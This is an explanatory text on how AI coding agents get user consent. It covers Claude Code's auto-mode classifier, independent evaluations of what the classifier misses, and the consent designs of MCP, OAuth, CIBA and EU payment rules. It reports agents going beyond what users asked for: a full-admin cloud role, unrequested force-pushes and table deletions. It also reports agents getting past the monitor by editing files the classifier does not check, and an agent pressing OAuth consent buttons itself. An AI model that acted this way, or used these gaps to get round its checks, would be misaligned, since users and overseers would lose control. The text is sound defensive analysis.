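Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview and a safer alternative to turning off permission checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

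In auto mode, Claude Code usually doesn't ask the user for approval. Instead, a classifier checks whether what the user has already typed gives consent for the agent's proposed action. This leaves the agent no answer to misreport, but the classifier may find consent that the user never gave.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

Claude Code puts each proposed action through the same steps:

1. It applies the user's permission rules.
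2. If no rule settles the matter, it allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

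A user's saved rules could let most commands bypass the classifier, so Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow any code, such as one covering every Python command, while auto mode is on. Narrower rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply. Anthropic warns that even these can let a destructive argument through, and it offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier.

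Edits in the working folder skip the classifier because checking each one would slow down routine coding and developers can inspect them afterwards through version control. An independent test later found a weakness in this exemption.

### How the classifier decides whether the user consented

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

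Its written rules have an order of precedence. Some prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on sending private data to outsiders. A listed exception or the user's explicit consent can override others, which cover destructive actions. That consent has to be specific. "Force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. "Clean up the repo" does not, and "you can force-push" is too general because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an instruction. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

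Anthropic's announcement of August 2026 gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier detected that the role went far beyond the request.

A user can also set limits in the conversation. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent cannot lift the limit by deciding that a condition has been met. But the classifier reads these limits from the conversation each time it checks an action, so compacting the conversation can remove them, as it may have removed Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

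### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness strips out the agent's own messages, its descriptions of tool calls, and tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes tool results because planted text usually enters a session through them. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

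Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. The company suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame the decision. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore serve largely to let legitimate work through, but they make the classifier somewhat less safe because it can read too much into them.

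The filter has a gap because the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that may come with the repository, so someone other than the user may have written it. Anthropic guards against a similar risk by ignoring auto mode settings stored in the project folder, since a repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

Without tool results, the classifier can't check where the agent got its information. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job, and the agent cancels "job abc123". The classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted text.

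*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same recorded actions, with and without tool results, using a checking procedure adapted from Qwen Code, another coding agent. Without tool results, the models approved 60% of the job cancellations that broke the rule, even when the request stated exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel, because the command often contained only a job number. With tool results included, they approved 4%.

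The difference is large, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made the wrong choice. The actions came from harmless requests and the tool results contained no planted text, so the test measured the benefit of including tool results but not the danger. When the request didn't state whose jobs were allowed, including them didn't help overall.

Anthropic has since recovered some of the lost information through trusted rendering, done for a model instead of a person. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness itself runs `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, and gives the classifier the result. The harness also checks whether the destination of a push is public.

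### Consent when one agent delegates to another

Whether auto mode treats text as consent depends heavily on whether the text appears in a user message. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode by instructing an agent to propose particular tool calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally contains the developer's standing instructions, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message.

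Treating a user message as authorization is reasonable if the user really wrote it, but a subagent receives the main agent's instructions as user messages. If the main agent tells a subagent to delete a set of remote branches, the deletion looks fully authorized from inside the subagent, even if the user only asked for a tidy repository.

Auto mode checks for the user's consent when the main agent delegates to a subagent, while the classifier still has access to both the user's words and the agent's decision to delegate. The classifier can block the subagent from starting. If the subagent starts, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report in case the subagent was misled by something it read.

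The check at the start judges a description of the task before any specific actions exist, so approving a handover is like approving a standing grant. If the description is vague and the classifier lets it through, later checks inside the subagent may treat it as the user's own instruction. The check at the end runs after the subagent has acted, so it can't prevent or undo those actions. If it finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached to protect it from relying on a compromised report.

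### Real consent that doesn't cover the action

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ordinary actions came from its employees' use of Claude Code. The overreaching actions also came from real sessions, where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. Anthropic generated the data leaks artificially.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
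|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also allows some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, since the agent can look for another way. At a rate of 0.4%, false alarms would occur about once in 250 ordinary actions.

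The classifier's 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions. Even if these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They weren't, and some were included because an employee had refused them, so human review had already caught part of the set.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, one user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) didn't mention a force-push, but the classifier accepted it as consent to one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as a general one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

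Marta's assistant made the same error when it treated her approval of 50 euros as covering a late fee too. A remark in a conversation isn't tied to an exact action, so how far it extends is a matter of interpretation. Auto mode moves that interpretation from the agent to a model less geared toward finishing the task. This is an improvement, but the consent is no more precise.

In March, Anthropic concluded that Claude Code's auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

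### The same dangerous commands shown to 1,053 people

By August, Anthropic was arguing that auto mode was at least as safe as the average user's review. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a permission prompt's text changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command.

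The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 it allowed a command that the tester had refused.

A second check by the same testers would have added little, since they had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't show how any one person changed over a session. The difference still fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because nearly all of them are harmless.

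The artificial setting could have affected the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, which might have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, the classifier would still catch more than twice as many as those users would.

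A more serious limitation is that the commands tested were clearly dangerous, and the March results suggest that the classifier recognizes danger well. When it misses a dangerous command, the command is usually dangerous only if the user didn't mean to allow it. A real user has an advantage over the testers in judging such commands, because the user knows what "clean up the PR" was supposed to mean. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people overlook obvious dangers among routine prompts, but weak evidence about whether the classifier or a person is better at judging the limits of an approval.

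### How people treat prompts in their own work

Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. The 97% alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts are for safe commands that an attentive user would also approve. The contrast with plans is more informative. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is unsafe, but the contrast still shows that users push back when they care about the question and have enough information to judge it.

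Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Without the classifier, these users would often let the agent act with no review.

Anthropic then compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" means damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

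This result agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode itself reduces serious harm. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so users who follow that advice will do some of their riskiest work with manual approval. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

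Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells models for long tasks, and the same announcement promotes auto mode as a way to leave them running for hours. The announcement also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic published several unflattering figures, including the 17%, but it also chose the comparisons. The experiment mainly compares auto mode with people clicking through prompts, not with careful reviewers or better prompts.

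Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, then tested the classifier again after Anthropic had strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. The result is good for users, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was already only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts.

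Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. However, Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a harmful third-party package that the agent runs as a routine part of testing a project.

Wu and colleagues tested a similar weakness with the tasks they used for Caper, in which the harm is hidden inside a tool. With auto mode as the approver, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In one, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. The user had consented to that exact command but presumably didn't know what it would do. When Caper took over approval in the same harness, the rate of harm fell to 6.9%. These runs used OpenAI's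 GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the rates don't describe Anthropic's model. Anthropic's model has the same underlying problem, though, because it isn't shown a command's effects either.

### What happens when the request is ambiguous

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on the limits of consent. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many targets they could cover and whether they concerned a production system. For each one, a reference answer listed the targets the agent was allowed to change. A typical request asked the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also contained similarly named jobs.

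The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A model judged whether each action stayed within the reference answer, and a human checker agreed with the model's judgment on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the reference answer.

Part of that figure comes from the exemption for file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored files. The classifier didn't check these edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. Outside a test, editing a local file would rarely cancel a job on a shared cluster, though some teams control their infrastructure through such files.

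The other 160 actions are a better test of the classifier's judgement. It allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Auto mode raised the share of whole tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues ran their test in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. In November, Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks on a much newer version of Claude Code, with newer models as both the agent and the classifier.

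| Test | Version | Overreaching actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | March 2026; classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | April 2026; agent on Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Yang and colleagues, the same requests | Claude Code 2.1.311; agent on Sonnet 5.5, classifier on Sonnet 5 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

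The last two rows don't clearly show progress. The classifier originally allowed 13 of Yang and colleagues' 24 out-of-scope actions, but when they submitted the same actions twice more, it allowed 10 and then 16. The later rate could therefore be about as high as the earlier one. As Ji and colleagues stress, these results also don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were designed to be hard and most actions in ordinary use aren't.

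Yang and colleagues also found that the test's reference answers often depend on unstated rules. Ji and colleagues describe these answers as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. But of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. For example, some requests referred to "the stale jobs" without "my", yet the answer permitted only the user's own jobs, a limit that nobody could have known from reading the session.

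This only partly excuses the classifier. Under Anthropic's rules, a target the agent guessed is unauthorized, even if the guess is right. An approver that followed those rules would block such actions and have the agent ask which jobs the user meant. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which seems to work against the classifier's rules in ambiguous cases.

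Stating the missing rule helped far more than anything else the researchers tried. They added one sentence to each request to specify, for example, whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's classifier then allowed 8% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67%, and blocked 2% of permitted actions, down from 42%. When the agent restarted the 128 tasks with the added sentence, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

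Using a stronger classifier did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The model also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set, up from 23.

The added sentences came from the reference answers, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong. Still, the result suggests that much of the classifier's apparent poor judgement is due to missing information, which the agent could often get by asking one question.

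Neither study tested people on these tasks. An outsider would probably have done badly too, but if the prompt had shown whose job it was, the user who made the request might have recognized at once that it belonged to a colleague.

### Showing people what an action would complete

The August experiment compared the classifier with people who saw an ordinary permission prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether people decide better with a different display. It focused on actions that look harmless alone but break a rule when combined with earlier steps.

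In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A misleading note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

The researchers' alternative is the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software outside the agent records every tool call and tracks where each file's contents came from, using a cautious rule:

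*origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)*

A new file's origins include everything the agent read to make it, even sources the agent copied nothing from. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons, it shows the combined effect, here that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the rule, so the user has to decide.

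Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Half of the requests were unsafe, so each screen had 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
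| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them reflects how those facts were organized. After adjustment for factors such as the type of task, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger may therefore help more than the log, but the study doesn't establish that it does. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the ledger.

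People also became slightly more reluctant to approve legitimate requests as they saw more evidence. Approvals of these requests fell by about 6 points from the first screen to the last, while unsafe approvals fell by about 31 points, so general suspicion probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and hadn't registered it in advance.

Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. But the two groups saw different unsafe requests, and the volunteers had only to review 12 decisions, with something wrong in half of them. A developer who sees one dangerous command after fifty harmless ones has a much harder time catching it. The study shows that better evidence can improve decisions when people are paying attention, but not that it would keep them attentive through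 a long session.

The ledger also depends on accurate records. In a separate test without human reviewers, its monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 with complete records and 51 when parts of the record were missing. A user who trusts a clear but mistaken summary might do worse than one who has to read the log.

The researchers also had the monitor block any action it judged a violation or couldn't assess. With a small open model as the agent, unauthorized actions took effect in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The researchers suggest letting software decide the cases it can assess and asking people about the rest, stating what evidence is missing.

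Dividing the work this way would also limit the time spent reviewing. At 33 seconds each, a hundred approvals would take a developer almost an hour, so a screen like the ledger is practical only if other safeguards keep the number of questions small.

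## Consent screens and user questions in OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

The company that makes Claude Code also makes its permission prompt. When an agent needs access to an account with another service, such as Marta's email or accounting service, that service can ask her for consent directly. Most services do this through OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password.

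### How OAuth obtains consent

Suppose Marta wants her assistant to read the invoices she keeps with an online accounting service.

1. The assistant's software opens the accounting service's page in Marta's browser. The request identifies the application and lists the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. Marta signs in, and the service shows her a consent screen with the application's name and the scopes.
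3. If she approves, the service sends her browser back to the application with a short-lived code.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its later requests.

The application chooses which scopes to request and passes along the authorization code, but it doesn't display the consent screen. It also can't turn a refusal into consent, because only the accounting service can issue a token.

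OAuth is weaker at limiting what the consent covers. A scope such as "read invoices" or "make payments" describes a kind of access, so the token works as a standing grant. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose token lasts an hour and can be renewed for far longer. The agent would use the same credential to delete an entire environment as to make a harmless request to list resources.

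### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, released by Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as an invoice lookup. An MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to the server and calls the tools. MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

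The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it prescribes no interface for this. Authorization is optional. Remote servers that support it use OAuth, with the MCP client as the application and the MCP server as the service it accesses. Servers that run as local programs take their credentials from the environment in which they start, and those credentials apply to every call, which is close to ambient authority.

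### When one identity stands for many clients

Some MCP servers are proxies that pass requests on to another company's service. A proxy may use a single fixed identity with that service, whichever client is using the proxy. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how this can make the proxy a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

When Marta first connects her assistant through the proxy, the accounting service shows a consent screen for the proxy's access to her account. She agrees, and the service stores a record of her consent in her browser. If a different client later requests access through the same proxy, the service recognizes the proxy, finds the record and skips the consent screen. The new client can then reach Marta's invoices, although she has never heard of it. The service's record is accurate, since she did approve the proxy, but the proxy should also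 have kept a record of which clients she approved.

MCP now requires that record. Before sending a user on to the accounting service, the proxy must check whether this user has approved this client. If not, it must show its own consent page, which names the client, lists the permissions requested and gives the address that will receive the tokens. Any stored note of the user's consent must name the client. The proxy must also wait for the user's approval before it stores the value needed to complete the login, because otherwise the login could succeed without the consent page.

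Marta may therefore see two consent screens in a row, one for letting the assistant use the proxy and another for letting the proxy use her account. This is inconvenient, but her answer to one doesn't imply her answer to the other.

The fault arises where clients can register with a proxy automatically. MCP has deprecated that form of registration in favour of a description that each client publishes at its own web address, but proxies that still support the old form need the safeguard. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* points out that the published description proves who controls a web domain but not which program on the user's own computer will receive the code. Marta could see the correct name of a well-known application on the consent screen while a different program waits to receive the code. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026)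 therefore requires the service to display where the code will go, and recommends an extra warning when the destination is the user's own machine.

MCP also bans "token passthrough", in which a server accepts a token without checking that the token was issued for it, then forwards the token to another service, such as an accounting service. An MCP server must refuse any token issued for another recipient, and it must obtain a separate token to call the accounting service. If it forwarded a token instead, the accounting service might treat the request as already checked by the MCP server, and its logs might attribute the request to the wrong party. Like the rule about consent records, the ban keeps an intermediary from obscuring who gave permission to whom.

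The guidance on how many permissions to request is less convincing. It recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and requesting more as needed, partly because people decline consent screens with long lists. But if a server doesn't indicate which permissions a client needs at first, the client requests all the permissions the server advertises. The stated reason is that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose, so the account service and the user can decide during consent which permissions to grant. Marta would have to decide before the assistant starts work, when she knows very little about what it will need.

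### Questions that pass through the client

With OAuth, the user approves access in advance. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can also ask the user a question during a task, which MCP calls elicitation. The protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the client displays the server's question and sends back the answer. In URL mode, the client opens a web page that it can't read, and the user answers there.

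*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example of form mode with a tool that deletes files. When the client calls the tool, the server replies that it needs input before deleting anything, and includes the question "Delete 3 files?" with a yes-or-no field. The client shows this to the user and then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The server can also include a block of data for the client to return unchanged, so that the server doesn't have to store the unfinished call.

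That block passes through the client, so the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat it as if an attacker had written it. If the data affects authorization, the server must seal the block with a keyed hash or similar protection and reject it if the check fails. The block should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the important parameters, so that a block issued for deleting three particular files won't be accepted with a request to delete others. The block could still be used twice, so a server that needs single use must keep its own record of which blocks have been used. The protocol's official Python SDK seals and checks the block automatically.

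This design is careful, but it protects the question better than the answer. The user's reply contains only the word "accept" and the contents of the form, with no signature. A server can verify that it sent a question about these three files, but it has to trust the client that a person said yes. If ordinary harness code displays the form and reads the click, form mode is about as reliable as Claude Code's permission prompts. If the model can fill in the form, the approval is in-band. The server can't tell which kind of client it is dealing with.

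The specification forbids form mode for secrets that grant access or authorize transactions, such as passwords, access keys, tokens and payment credentials. The rule doesn't cover decisions, so a server may use a form to ask a user to approve deleting a database. In the July announcement, Supabase, which hosts databases, says it plans to use elicitation to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. Cloudflare also mentions approvals as a use.

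Such a form is better for catching honest mistakes than a question from the agent. The server can write the question from the call it received, so Marta would learn that the call deletes three files even if her assistant would have mistakenly described it as deleting one. However, the message is free text and could be just "Delete 3 files?", without naming the files.

### Pages the client can't read

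In URL mode, the server sends a web address and a short explanation. An "accept" from the client means only that Marta agreed to open the page. Her actual decision, or her password, goes from the page to the server, and the client does not directly receive the outcome. The client repeats the original call, and the server uses its own information to determine whether she has finished.

| | Form mode | URL mode |
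|---|---|---|
| Who displays the question | The client | A web page outside the client |
| Who carries the answer | The client | The user's browser |
| What the client must do | Show which server is asking; let the user edit, decline or cancel | Show the full address; ask before opening it; never load it in advance; keep the client and the model from reading the page |
| What the server must do | Never ask for secrets | Keep personal data and ready-made access out of the address; verify who opens the page |

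If the web address reached someone other than Marta and that person completed the page, the server might attach their account to her session. The server must therefore confirm that the user who completes the page is the one whose client started the request, for example by comparing the browser login with the identity behind the MCP connection. The server must make this check itself, since a client could give it a false identity.

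MCP introduced URL mode in November 2025, and the specification warns that the design may change. The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agents, has already adapted URL mode's rules for opening pages, including the one that keeps the language model from seeing the page or what the user types.

The main drawback of using a web page is the extra work for server developers, who have to provide the page, identify visitors and store any resulting tokens. A yes-or-no form needs none of this, so developers will presumably use it for many approvals, including some that should go through the stronger web page channel.

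### Asking on the user's own device

URL mode still needs Marta at a browser. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA), a standard by Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), covers situations where that isn't practical, such as a phone call to a call centre or a payment at a shop's terminal. The application sends its request directly to the account service, identifying Marta and listing the scopes it wants. The service contacts Marta, typically on her phone, checks her identity and asks for her decision. If she approves, the application checks back until the token is ready, collects it after a notification, or receives it directly from the service.

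The service gets Marta's answer from her device, so an agent can't supply or alter it. Each request has its own identifier, which expires and can be exchanged for a token only once.

The application may attach a short "binding message", which appears both on the phone and on the device where the request began, so the user can confirm that the two belong together. The standard suggests something like a random code, such as "W4SCT". This works well for a person at a petrol pump, because they know what they are buying. But Marta may not know what her assistant is doing when her phone buzzes, and she couldn't find out from a matching code.

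Developers have therefore turned the binding message into a description of the action. ConnectID (2026), an Australian profile of CIBA, makes the message mandatory and requires a readable statement of purpose. In *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, the login company Auth0's guide to using CIBA with agents, the sample program displays "Do you want to call example?" with a value from the tool call. Such a message can be trusted rendering if fixed code outside the agent's control fills in the value, but if the model writes the message, it is narration on a more trustworthy screen. CIBA lets applications sign their requests, but a signature doesn't make the message accurate.

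The same sample requests a general permission to trade. Even if the message described one order accurately, the token wouldn't be limited to that order, and the program would have to enforce the limit itself. Human approval also offers little protection against a compromised agent if the agent wrote the message, though Auth0 writes that such an agent can't carry out sensitive actions without explicit human approval.

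CIBA can optionally protect users from unwanted prompts by requiring each request to include a code that the user knows. Applications must ask the user for the code every time and may not store it. This suits a call centre better than an assistant, because if Marta typed the code into the chat, it would stay in the conversation the assistant works from.

### Stating exactly what the user approves

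*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) addresses the vagueness of scopes by adding a parameter, `authorization_details`, that lets an application send structured data about the access it wants. Marta's assistant could request one payment of 50 euros to the tuner's account instead of requesting "make payments". The bank could then build its consent screen from those fields and limit the token to that payment.

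The assistant still supplies the fields, but it gains little by misstating them. If it enters the wrong account number, Marta sees that number, and the token is valid only for that account. This holds as long as the bank displays every field that matters and checks the later payment against the details she approved. It doesn't protect Marta if she doesn't notice the error.

The standard does not tell applications which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft extension, proposes that services publish this information. Under the draft, a service could also refuse a request that lacks detail and return the details the application must get approved. This would be useful for agents because the bank, which knows what the payment involves, would write the details of the request, and the assistant would only pass them to the consent screen.

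CIBA accepts additional parameters, so a bank could combine the two standards and show the structured details on Marta's phone. In these designs, one party often displays the screen while another supplies the information on it.

| Method | Who draws the screen | Who supplies the text about the action | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth | Account service | Account service, from scopes the application chose | A kind of access, for as long as the token lasts |
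| MCP form mode | MCP client | MCP server | One call, if the server binds the question to it |
| MCP URL mode | Owner of the web page | Owner of the web page | Whatever the page specifies |
| CIBA | Account service, on the user's device | Application, in the binding message | The scopes requested |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Account service | Account service, from details the application sent | The listed details, if the service enforces them |

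### When the agent is using the browser

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) demonstrated that an agent working in a signed-in browser can press the consent button itself. A click on a web page is therefore evidence that the approval came from the user's session, but not that the user gave it.

An agent that can operate the user's browser weakens every form of consent that relies on the browser. OAuth's separation between the application and the consent screen doesn't help if the application can operate the screen. The extra consent page that MCP requires of proxies has the same problem. In URL mode, the server may check the visitor's identity by the login session, and an agent in Marta's session would pass that check. The rule against letting the model read the page helps only if the client opens the page somewhere the agent can't reach. Roesner and colleagues solved this for desktop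 programs by having the operating system distinguish physical clicks from simulated ones, but a remote website ordinarily doesn't have that information.

Hossen proposes that the service check each request against a list of exactly what the user's task authorizes, such as access by one named application to one named account. The service receives this list before the agent starts and refuses any request that isn't on it, regardless of who pressed the approval button. In Hossen's tests, the service rejected the unauthorized request in all 70 runs with this check, and the approved action went through in all 73 runs in which the user's task had named it. Instructing the model that only the user's task could authorize access was much less reliable, and one model given only that instruction still completed 7 of 10 unauthorized approvals.

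The result is clear-cut partly because the authorized tasks specified either the application and account or the exact address to register. A request such as "connect whatever you need to sort out my invoices" includes none of these details, so someone other than the agent would have to write the list. Services would also have to agree to receive such lists, and the tests used a mock service built for the purpose.

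The other option is to take the decision out of the browser, which CIBA can do if the prompt reaches a device the agent doesn't control. Auth0's guide lists push notifications, text messages and email as ways to reach the user, but email would be a poor choice for Marta, whose assistant reads her inbox. For access to her bank account, the service should also ask for something the browser session can't provide, such as a fingerprint on her phone.

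## Payment approvals tied to an amount and a payee

European banks ask customers to approve many online payments, for example with a fingerprint on their phone. EU law requires banks to tie each approval to one amount and one payee, a rule known as dynamic linking. The rule is older than shopping agents, but it prevents several mistakes that Marta's assistant could make.

### Dynamic linking under EU law

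PSD2, the EU's payment services directive of 2015, requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer has to give two different kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint, and the check produces an authentication code. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets four conditions:

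- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The law leaves the choice of technology open. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures, among other methods.

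Suppose Marta's assistant asks the bank to pay the tuner 50 euros, and the bank uses signatures. The bank sends the amount and payee from that order to its app on Marta's phone. She reads them and confirms with her fingerprint. The app then uses a secret key *k*, stored on the phone, to compute

*code = Sign_k(50.00 EUR, tuner's account, order number)*

and the bank checks this code against the order it is about to carry out. If the assistant has meanwhile raised the order to 58 euros to cover the late fee, the code doesn't match, and the bank has to ask Marta again. The same happens if the order now names another account. The order number isn't part of Article 5, but it makes the code single-use.

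Marta still has to notice if the assistant has chosen the wrong tuner. The code also isn't tied to what she is buying, so a payment of the right amount to the right shop could still be for the wrong goods.

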